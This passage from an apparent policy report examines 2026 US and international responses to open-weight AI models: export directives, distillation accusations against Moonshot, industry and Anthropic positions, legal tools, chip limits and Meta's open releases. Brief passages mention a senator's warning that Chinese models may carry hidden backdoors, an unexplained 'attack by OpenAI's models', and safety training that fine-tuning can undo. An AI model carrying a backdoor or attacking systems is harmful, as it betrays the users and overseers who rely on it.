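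The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By then OpenAI also appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had in practice become a compulsory approval system.

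Officials had acted only against closed models, but people who worked on open ones were alarmed. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, written with Nathan Lambert in the week after the directive, Xu feared that the next action would hit open source, on purpose or by accident. A rule like the June directive would hurt open developers more than it hurt Anthropic, which lost 18 days of sales and could then switch its models back on. A company that publishes weights can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads them, so such a rule would forbid it to publish at all.

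### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within days Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology. The administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which he said plays "a vital role" in open innovation, but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American companies' models. Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

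Moonshot denied that it had distilled K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak and quotes Lambert's view that, given the timing, Fable 5 "likely" had no role as a teacher. The dates support Lambert. Fable was unavailable from 12 June until the end of the month, and Moonshot presented its finished model 16 days later. Moonshot could not plausibly have collected Fable's answers and trained a 2.8-trillion-weight model on them in that time.

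K3's developer could perhaps have used some of Fable's answers in the much shorter last stage of fine-tuning. It could also have copied older American models, which Lambert's argument about Fable doesn't rule out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the same week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. The public evidence is too limited to show how much American models contributed to K3.

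The accusation was still politically useful because it let the administration attack Chinese companies while defending open weights. The alleged offence was copying, so the accusation did not apply to American open models or to Chinese ones trained independently.

Senator Tom Cotton gave different reasons for restricting Chinese models. He wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that defence contractors used coding tools from Cursor, a company whose programming agent was based on Kimi. He also warned that Chinese models might contain backdoors (hidden flaws that their makers could exploit) and that inspection offered limited assurance against them. This is a good argument for keeping such models out of military software, but a poor one for stopping a shop from running a Chinese chatbot. It is also unrelated to whether Moonshot copied anyone.

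That July, officials discussed measures including emergency restrictions on transactions, a ban on government use, warnings from regulators, and informal pressure such as calling companies before hostile congressional committees, according to Just Security. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that such pressure would be "slower and more durable" than a ban. The White House preferred banning particular models to imposing blanket restrictions, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder.

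### What the companies asked for

The industry letter of 24 July and Dario Amodei's reply for Anthropic three days later both opposed a general ban. Amodei wrote that a ban on American businesses' use of Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." They differed on most other points:

| Policy | Microsoft's industry letter | Anthropic's reply |
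|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Opposed | Opposed as a general measure |
| Chips for China | No demand | End sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and stop smuggling |
| Distillation | Use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying | Have the government deter industrial-scale copying |
| Testing | Favours evaluation, but proposes no duty to test | Compulsory before release for all sufficiently capable models |
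| Public support | More computing power for start-ups and researchers, with shared datasets and tools | No demand |

Amodei calls for chip controls because his main worry is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. He says that whether the model is open is irrelevant to this danger, since the worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. But chip controls would still greatly affect open models, because Chinese laboratories publish the best ones and would train weaker models with fewer chips.

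The two documents are closer on distillation than they look. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the industry letter supported it. The signatories describe distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology, but accept that companies may have a legitimate complaint when somebody copies a closed model unlawfully. Amodei says he wants the same targeted approach. Neither document specifies the penalty, though the practical effect depends almost entirely on it. If Anthropic could win damages in court from a company that broke its terms, American businesses could keep using that company's models, but if the government put the company on the Entity List, those businesses might lose access to its next model.

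An article in Just Security proposes sending such disputes to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American companies' rights. Anthropic would then have to prove its accusation, which it does not have to do if officials treat copying as a national security threat.

The sharpest disagreement is about testing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants dangerous abilities found before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is risky but possible with a closed model. Nobody can recall published weights, so acting after harm appears would be too late.

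But a compulsory test is only useful if a model can fail it, and a developer is not allowed to publish a model that fails. Anthropic therefore opposes a ban on all open weights while supporting a system that could ban individual open models. These positions are consistent, and Anthropic took the same view of closed models in June, when its statement on the Fable directive said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

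Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought this possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Without such an agreement, American testing could stop American companies from using a dangerous Chinese model, but not the people Amodei worries about.

### Who stood to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia, which sells chips for running open models, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with more than 25 other companies to promote these models as defensive tools. The chip controls that Amodei wanted would also hurt Nvidia.

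Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to open models on their clouds. Microsoft, which organised the open weights letter, was also considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products, according to Cotton's letter. Hosting providers such as Together AI and Fireworks AI would have little to sell without open weights. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* points out that the model developers among the first signatories, such as Meta and Mistral, already published weights. Uber, Spotify and many other signatories mainly buy AI, so they gain when competition lowers its price.

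OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because both sell mostly closed models. Neither signed the letter at first, but both did within days. Greenberg reports that Sam Altman said he wanted the United States to win "both in open source and proprietary models". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pointed to the company's open Gemma models. Signing also required little of them, because the letter does not oblige any company to publish anything, and a company can oppose a ban while keeping its best model closed.

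Anthropic, whose business depends on closed models, was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that such laboratories or their allies had proposed, every three to five months, that open models be banned, but did not say which laboratories. Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

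### Lambert's charge and Anthropic's answer

Nathan Lambert made a more detailed case against Anthropic on 12 July, accusing it of regulatory capture, which means steering rules to protect the company asking for them. Anthropic had published accusations of distillation and written to politicians but shared little technical evidence. Lambert argued that banning the accused companies would rid Anthropic of its cheapest competitors. He thought action on distillation would effectively ban nearly all Chinese open models in the United States, because products built on them depend on the next version being better.

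Lambert also argued that if Anthropic's models were as powerful as it said, the company should be able to stop people from copying them through its service. If it couldn't, and the models were really dangerous, he thought it shouldn't offer them to the public through that service.

Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal." In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Axios interprets his position as an attempt to regulate chips, distillation and testing instead.

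Amodei's reply is persuasive about motive. He publicly rejected the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly, and he asked for tests that would bind his own company. Anthropic had also supported the government's power to block models in the same statement that it used to protest losing Fable, which a company that cared only about its market probably would not have done.

It is less persuasive about effects, which are Lambert's main concern. A policy can entrench a company whatever its chief executive intends. Action on distillation would remove most competition if officials acted on accusations alone, but not if they punished only proven fraud. Amodei didn't say what standard of proof he wanted. Lambert's point about security is weaker. A service with hundreds of millions of users can't easily tell a customer with many questions from a competitor collecting answers through many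 accounts, even if the company running it can build a powerful model. Lambert has interests too, since he worked on open models at Ai2 and his publication, Interconnects AI, signed the industry letter.

### The August exemption

On 4 August officials met the leading AI companies at the White House to go through the review framework that Trump had ordered in June. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework asks only the makers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities to submit them for testing. American open-weight models are exempt. This exemption is broader than the one Reflection AI requested in June, which was based on capability.

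*オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (クラウド Watch, 2026) calls the exemption of open-weight models from the US AI safety review a strange place to draw the line. The exemption does look backwards, because nobody can correct mistakes with open models. It did little to reduce safety in August, when the best American open models were well behind the closed ones. But it depends on how a company releases a model and not on what the model can do, so it would also cover an American open model as good at hacking as Mythos. In principle, a company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

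The White House would not publish the framework, and only a select group of companies would know its details, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found smaller laboratories unhappy about this. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as an unanswered question. Open developers therefore had an exemption that they couldn't read and that officials could change without telling them. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping even the voluntary review would be risky, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review "voluntary" in name only.

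### The September accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

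The accord covers how a company supervises its own work, so it can apply to both open and closed models. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, accepted it, and Meta released Muse Spark Open a month later. As reported, the commitments don't restrict publication, though an auditor could still advise against a release and a board might follow that advice. The accord did not cover the strongest open models, because their developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, did not sign it.

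Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules. Smaller open developers would then face a new cost. Meta can easily afford several layers of auditing, but an audit might take up a noticeable share of the budget of a non-profit like Ai2.

### Congress in late 2026

Several bills in Congress would have affected open models, but none appears to have become law by early December. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the technical features of closed American models. A House committee approved it in April, a week after its introduction and three months before K3 became publicly known (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill's official title refers only to "closed-source" models, so it would not apply to people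 who distil open ones (U.S. Congress, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

In September another bill advanced that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It was in line with the Action Plan and relied on publicity rather than the ban Hawley had wanted.

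*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a draft bill to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The bill would create the statutory process that Anthropic had asked for in June and replace a patchwork of executive actions. Open developers might welcome that change if the law gave them clear tests and a right of appeal. Overriding state laws would also make another state bill like SB 1047 much less likely.

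On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that companies in every sector benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The industry evidently didn't regard the matter as settled. The next day, the Washington Sun reported that Congress was considering stricter chip export controls, the first of Amodei's three measures, in its annual defence bill.

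The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Lambert's forecast of a ban

In his July article, Lambert predicted that within six months, by 12 January 2027, the government would most likely "ban or indefinitely delay" any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He thought an open model that reached the level of Claude Mythos would trigger this.

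By early December the expected trigger for a ban had occurred, but the United States does not appear to have imposed one. K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 in the British and American tests, and Moonshot still published it on schedule. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in November. Lambert had also expected open models to get through government review more slowly than closed ones, because closed companies lobby better. Instead, the government held up Fable and GPT-5.6, then exempted American open models from review. China's government came closest to requiring permission for new open releases, with its draft export rules in October.

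Lambert was right that officials would seriously consider restrictions, and he wrote four days before K3 made the subject urgent. He also named a broad coalition of companies and a strong open model from an American developer as two things that might prevent a ban. The industry letter appeared twelve days later, and Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. His warning may have helped prompt the opposition that proved it wrong, although Microsoft and Nvidia had enough reasons of their own to organise.

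Congress could hardly pass a ban in the five weeks that remained of his six months, but the administration could put Moonshot on the Entity List, as Bessent had threatened in July, without Congress's approval. A listing would not stop anyone abroad from downloading K3.1 Pro, but it could scare American companies away from the strongest open models without affecting Meta's.

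## What governments can do about published weights

Besides using the Entity List, a government can require a licence to export an open model, ban its use, place duties on the companies that distribute it, demand tests before release, or limit the chips available for training the next one. Legislators designed most of these powers for physical goods, foreign companies or commercial services, and some work badly on a file that anyone can copy.

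### Export licences and public information

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. However, *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified software and technology from the export rules once someone makes them available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting them on a website that anyone can visit.

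The exception for published weights fits the way export licensing works. When a company wants to sell a machine tool abroad, officials can investigate the buyer and refuse the sale, but a file on a public website has no particular buyer. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

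The Commerce Department has already narrowed the exception for two kinds of published material. Some encryption software has to meet extra conditions, and files for making guns remain controlled if someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. Weights are also ready for a machine to use, so Commerce could try to treat them like the gun files by changing its own regulation, without waiting for Congress. A court might then block the change on free-speech grounds.

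Some open-weight models may not qualify for the exception. Anyone can download Devstral 2, but Mistral's licence gives large companies no rights to the model, which looks like a restriction on further distribution.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department issued a general control on model weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The AI diffusion rule, which also limited exports of advanced chips, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more (Mince, 2025, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*). Companies could not export such weights to the most restricted group of countries, which included China (Jenner & Block, *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). In other foreign countries, only companies from the most trusted countries could store them, and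 only in data centres with strict security.

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published models of any size. Its security guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), explicitly exempt "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore have published a controlled model for anyone in the world to download, even though it could not have sent the same file to a single laboratory in Shanghai.

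The Commerce Department had several reasons to exempt published weights. Security rules are meant to keep a model secret, which is no longer possible once its weights are published, and there was already an exception for public information. The department also judged at the time that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks, and the best of them were still weaker than the best closed models.

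The limit on closed models also rose as open models grew. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a closed model needed no licence if it took less computing to train than the most advanced published model. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export a closed one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. Officials therefore didn't have to restrict a model weaker than one already online, but foreign developers could loosen American controls by publishing their models. China's draft rules of October 2026 use the same 10²⁶ threshold and apply it to publication as well.

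### From a general rule to letters

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Commerce repealed most of it in November 2026 and deleted the category for model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Commerce could still write to individual companies, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that letter an "is informed" notice, in which Commerce confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain export. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but it applied the letter to nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military uses it feared.

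The essay questions whether such a notice can cover access to a closed model. A foreigner who uses Fable never receives the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology isn't a release. Commerce could answer that users can distil the model. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive. Commerce withdrew it a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the legal theory.

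The position is nearly the reverse for open models. Handing over weights is probably a release of technology, so Commerce would have a firmer basis for stopping a developer from sending unpublished weights to a foreign partner. But once the developer publishes the weights, the regulations no longer cover them. If Commerce sent the developer a letter the day before publication, a court might have to decide whether Commerce can forbid publication when publishing would end its authority over the weights.

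### Bernstein and the right to publish code

The American government has tried before to require a licence to publish software. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department, which then classed strong encryption as a weapon, told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment.

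The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's control list but still required licences. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning they let the government stop speech before anyone hears it. It also found that the rules lacked firm time limits, clear criteria and proper court review.

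*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the decision later in 1999 so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. The panel had also said it was not declaring all software to be speech. In 2001, another appeals court, in New York, ruled that code is speech but still upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

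An article in Lawfare argues that language models have an even stronger claim to protection than most code because they model human expression and consist of what developers extracted from it. On this view, they are "pure speech", and any restriction should face the courts' most demanding test. Researchers also communicate through weights. For example, scientists use training snapshots from Ai2 to check its claims about how its models learn.

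Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* doubts that even a model's answers are messages from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT could call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. The article accepts, however, that weights may have some First Amendment protection.

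Rozenshtein's argument seems the stronger one for finished weights, because almost nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks. But it doesn't extend to papers, training code or algorithms. Mark and Scher (2025) also conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, a developer like Ai2 that publishes everything has good legal protection for most of its work, while a company that publishes only weights may have little.

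Courts could also treat weights as protected speech and still allow some restrictions, as in the DVD case. A rule aimed at models that government testers had found could help make a pathogen would be much easier to defend than a ban on every large open model. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Going by the Bernstein decision, these would include short deadlines, clear criteria and prompt review by a judge.

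A Chinese company publishing from Beijing can't rely on the First Amendment, but its American users might be able to. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

### Bans on use and blacklists

The easiest place for a government to ban a model is in its own offices. It can tell departments not to buy products built on the model and require contractors to certify that they don't use it. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) lists federal purchasing rules among the means Washington has used to influence the values in AI models. A purchasing ban can also affect private customers, since a software company that sells to the army may not want to maintain a second version for everyone else.

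Banning private use takes more authority. A 2019 executive order lets the government block technology from foreign adversaries. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the order was meant for imports, so it would fit a Chinese model better than it fitted Fable. But the emergency powers behind the order do not extend to "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. Federal judges relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. If weights are informational materials, the president can't use these powers to ban a free download. Congress could still pass a separate law, as it did against TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law.

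Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would invite retaliation and leave other countries' markets to China. It compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices in the United States while Chinese makers won customers elsewhere. The comparison is fair with respect to markets, but a ban on weights would be much harder to enforce because people can download them without passing through customs.

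The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, such as chips, software and technical information. An American who downloads the company's published weights isn't sending it anything. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face used a compressed version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models. Brookings attributes the compressed version to Nvidia.

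Treasury sanctions, which Bessent also threatened in July 2026, can go further and forbid Americans from doing business with a company. Their effect on an open model would depend on its licence. For example, sanctions could make it illegal for a large hosting provider to sign the agreement it needs to offer K3. Americans might then lose the most convenient way to use K3 but still be able to download it.

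### Download sites and hosting providers

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Download sites and hosting providers are obvious candidates, because a few of them serve many users. Stout also thinks that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. According to Lawfare, ideas circulating in Washington in the summer of 2026 included making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

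A law could require download sites to delete a model. That would stop most casual users, but the first LLaMA kept spreading after Meta asked websites to remove it. K3 is far larger but still fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk.

Duties on hosting providers are more useful for large models, because few people can run K3 on their own machines. A provider can see suspicious requests, close accounts and keep filters in place that a downloader would remove. Hosts earn very little on each answer, so a host that is liable for any harm a model causes will probably drop the model. A duty to check customers and respond to warnings would cost less and keep the model available. In either case, a determined criminal can rent chips and run the weights privately, or use a host in another country.

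Governments can place similar duties on companies that rent out chips. Under the diffusion rule, cloud companies were to ask certain foreign customers training very large models whether they intended to export the models.

### Testing before release, and the European Union

Pre-release testing gives officials information about a model while they can still prevent copies from spreading. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that open and closed developers alike should have to reduce foreseeable risks. The American review framework of August 2026 exempts domestic open models. Mark and Scher class restrictions on open releases as a prior restraint, so if Congress made testing compulsory and let officials block a release, the law would also face the problem from Bernstein's case.

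The European Union already has compulsory rules. Its AI Act exempts open-source developers from preparing the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and business customers, if they publish the model's weights and basic information about it under a free licence. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data.

This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the diffusion rule, and the European Commission can also designate models itself. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above the Act's threshold, and Olmo 3 is well below it. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents,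 whether or not they publish the weights.

The Act gives developers of small models a modest reason to publish their weights, but it gives Meta no reason to publish those of Muse Spark 1.3. When Meta released the model in September 2026, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2, Constantin reports. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described 1.3 as competitive with Claude Fable 5.1. A model that strong almost certainly counts as a systemic risk, so Meta would gain no exemption by publishing it. Meta would have much the same duties either way, but some would be harder to fulfil after publication because it couldn't correct copies that people had already downloaded.

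Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, examine a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or distribution in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An order to withdraw an open model would have limited effect. Meta would have to stop distributing the file in Europe, and most European companies would probably stop using it, but copies already downloaded around the world would remain. The fine matters more for the next release. It is a serious threat to Meta, which has large European revenues, but less of one to a Chinese laboratory with few assets in Europe.

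### Limits on chips

A government can also act before there is a model to publish. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese laboratories could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The November 2026 rule that repealed the diffusion rule was mainly meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

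The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese laboratory below the limit could still fine-tune a model or serve some customers, but it couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if they are linked and share work, so a laboratory can't avoid the limit by splitting one training run among them.

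Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot usually has about six months between major releases and expects that gap to reach a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. KIberblick, citing The Information, says that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3 and that K4 might not appear until mid-2027. These forecasts are close to the worst case, since Commerce says it will consider licences case by case.

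Even so, the effect on how far open models lag the frontier could be large. Suppose each Moonshot model is five months behind the best closed one on the day it comes out, as K3.1 Pro was in hacking. Just before its successor appears, Moonshot's newest model would be 11 months behind with six months between releases, and 17 months behind with twelve. Other laboratories could fill the gap, but the Chinese ones are under the same rule.

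Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November. Sources told The Business Times that better defences against distillation at American companies had already delayed it, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, Chinese laboratories can make up for part of the chip shortage with better methods. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of chip limits have failed to open a lasting gap between the United States and China.

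The chip rule applies to both open and closed models, and it may strengthen the case for openness. A laboratory that is short of chips gains more when other companies run its model, so Moonshot might release fewer models but still publish the weights of all of them.

The table assumes that officials enforce each power properly and that copies of the current model are already in several countries.

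| Power | Removes existing copies? | Stops the next release? | Stops lawful use? | Stops malicious use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for weights | No | Yes, by domestic developers, if courts allow it | No | Only of models it keeps unpublished |
| Ban on government purchase | No | No | In government and among many contractors | No |
| Ban on private use | No | No, though it shrinks the market | Mostly, within the country | No |
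| Entity List | No | No, though it can make chips harder to get | No, though cautious companies may stop | No |
| Financial sanctions | No | No, though they cut the developer's income | Mainly where users need a contract with the developer | No |
| Duties on download sites | Only from those sites | No | Partly | Only by casual users |
| Duties on hosting providers | No | No | Hosted use, if providers drop the model | Only through those providers |
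| Pre-release testing with power to block | No | Yes, if the model fails and the developer must obey | No | Only if the tests find the danger |
| Limits on chips | No | Delays it | No | Delays the use of stronger models |

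## Who still releases strong models outside China, 2025–2026

If Chinese licensing rules or American chip rules slow China's laboratories, open models will stay near the frontier only with strong releases from developers elsewhere. Few developers outside China published such models for most of 2025 and 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without two American releases in October 2026, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The start-up Reflection AI published one of these, and Meta published the stronger one. Meta had led the field with Llama in 2024 and then stopped publishing its best work.

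### Meta closes its models and reopens one

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models and previewed a third, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion weights. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had raised Llama 4's benchmark scores by testing versions tuned for particular tasks, while the version it gave to users did worse. Meta never released Behemoth. In May 2025 the press reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to make it sufficiently better than the smaller models, and by July the company's new AI leaders were discussing a closed model instead.

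At the end of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A year earlier, he had argued that wide access to AI makes the world safer. The new caution may have been sincere, but Meta had no dangerous model to withhold at the time, and it held back Behemoth because the model wasn't good enough.

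Meta had by then hired Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, to run a new superintelligence lab. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised "new open source models" in the same family. But in May, Wang said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release.

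In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to publish Llama because it didn't sell access to models. That reasoning still largely applied when Meta kept Muse Spark private. In April 2026 few people could use the model outside Meta's own products, according to Fortune, so Meta had little revenue from access to lose. But it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that expects to sell its models later has a reason to keep them private before sales begin.

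Meta changed course again on 10 August, when it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a home computer with a single graphics card. Hugging Face (2026) describes it as distilled from the larger Muse models and released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Distillation let Meta publish a useful small model without releasing the larger ones used to train it, so Glimmer put little of Meta's lead at risk.

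Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day. He warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control superintelligence, and wrote that laboratories building AI mainly for institutions would tip the balance of power against individuals. He also defended distillation. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which it had introduced that month.

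Meta kept that promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each word fragment. Riley (2026) confirms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2. Before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta had released version 1.3 and, three days earlier, two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full.

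### What changed between May and October

Four things changed in those five months, and the public record doesn't show how much each of them mattered to Meta.

Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it refuse more reliably by itself, because people who download the weights don't get the filters that Meta can run around its own service. The open version came out after Muse Spark 1.3 but was weaker, so some observers suspected that this training had damaged it. Lambert thinks the training lowered its score by only about one point on a widely used index of model ability.

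That is a small drawback, but the protection is also limited, because fine-tuning can undo it and Meta offers tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open. Meta said the model met the thresholds in its own safety framework, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report, so outsiders couldn't check the detailed results until the release was irreversible.

The politics changed much more. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and American companies signed the open-weights letter within days. On 4 August the White House exempted American open models from its review, and Zuckerberg's essay followed six days later. According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), he said the United States had to rethink its policies if American companies were to lead in open models. Publishing a strong model also gave Meta a useful role in Washington as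 the American answer to Chinese laboratories.

Wang put this in terms of influence. Kitson reports that Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants its development centred in the United States. Wang also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome it if they adopted its principles. Zhang Huibin had made much the same argument for China's open models.

Customers had also become more interested in open models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes Meta's return to the rising cost of running AI and to companies wanting control over their models. According to Wing, American laboratories' share of traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, fell from about 70 percent to about 30 percent in a year. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese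 ones of similar size and ability, so Meta could hope for many users even if its model was somewhat behind Kimi K3.

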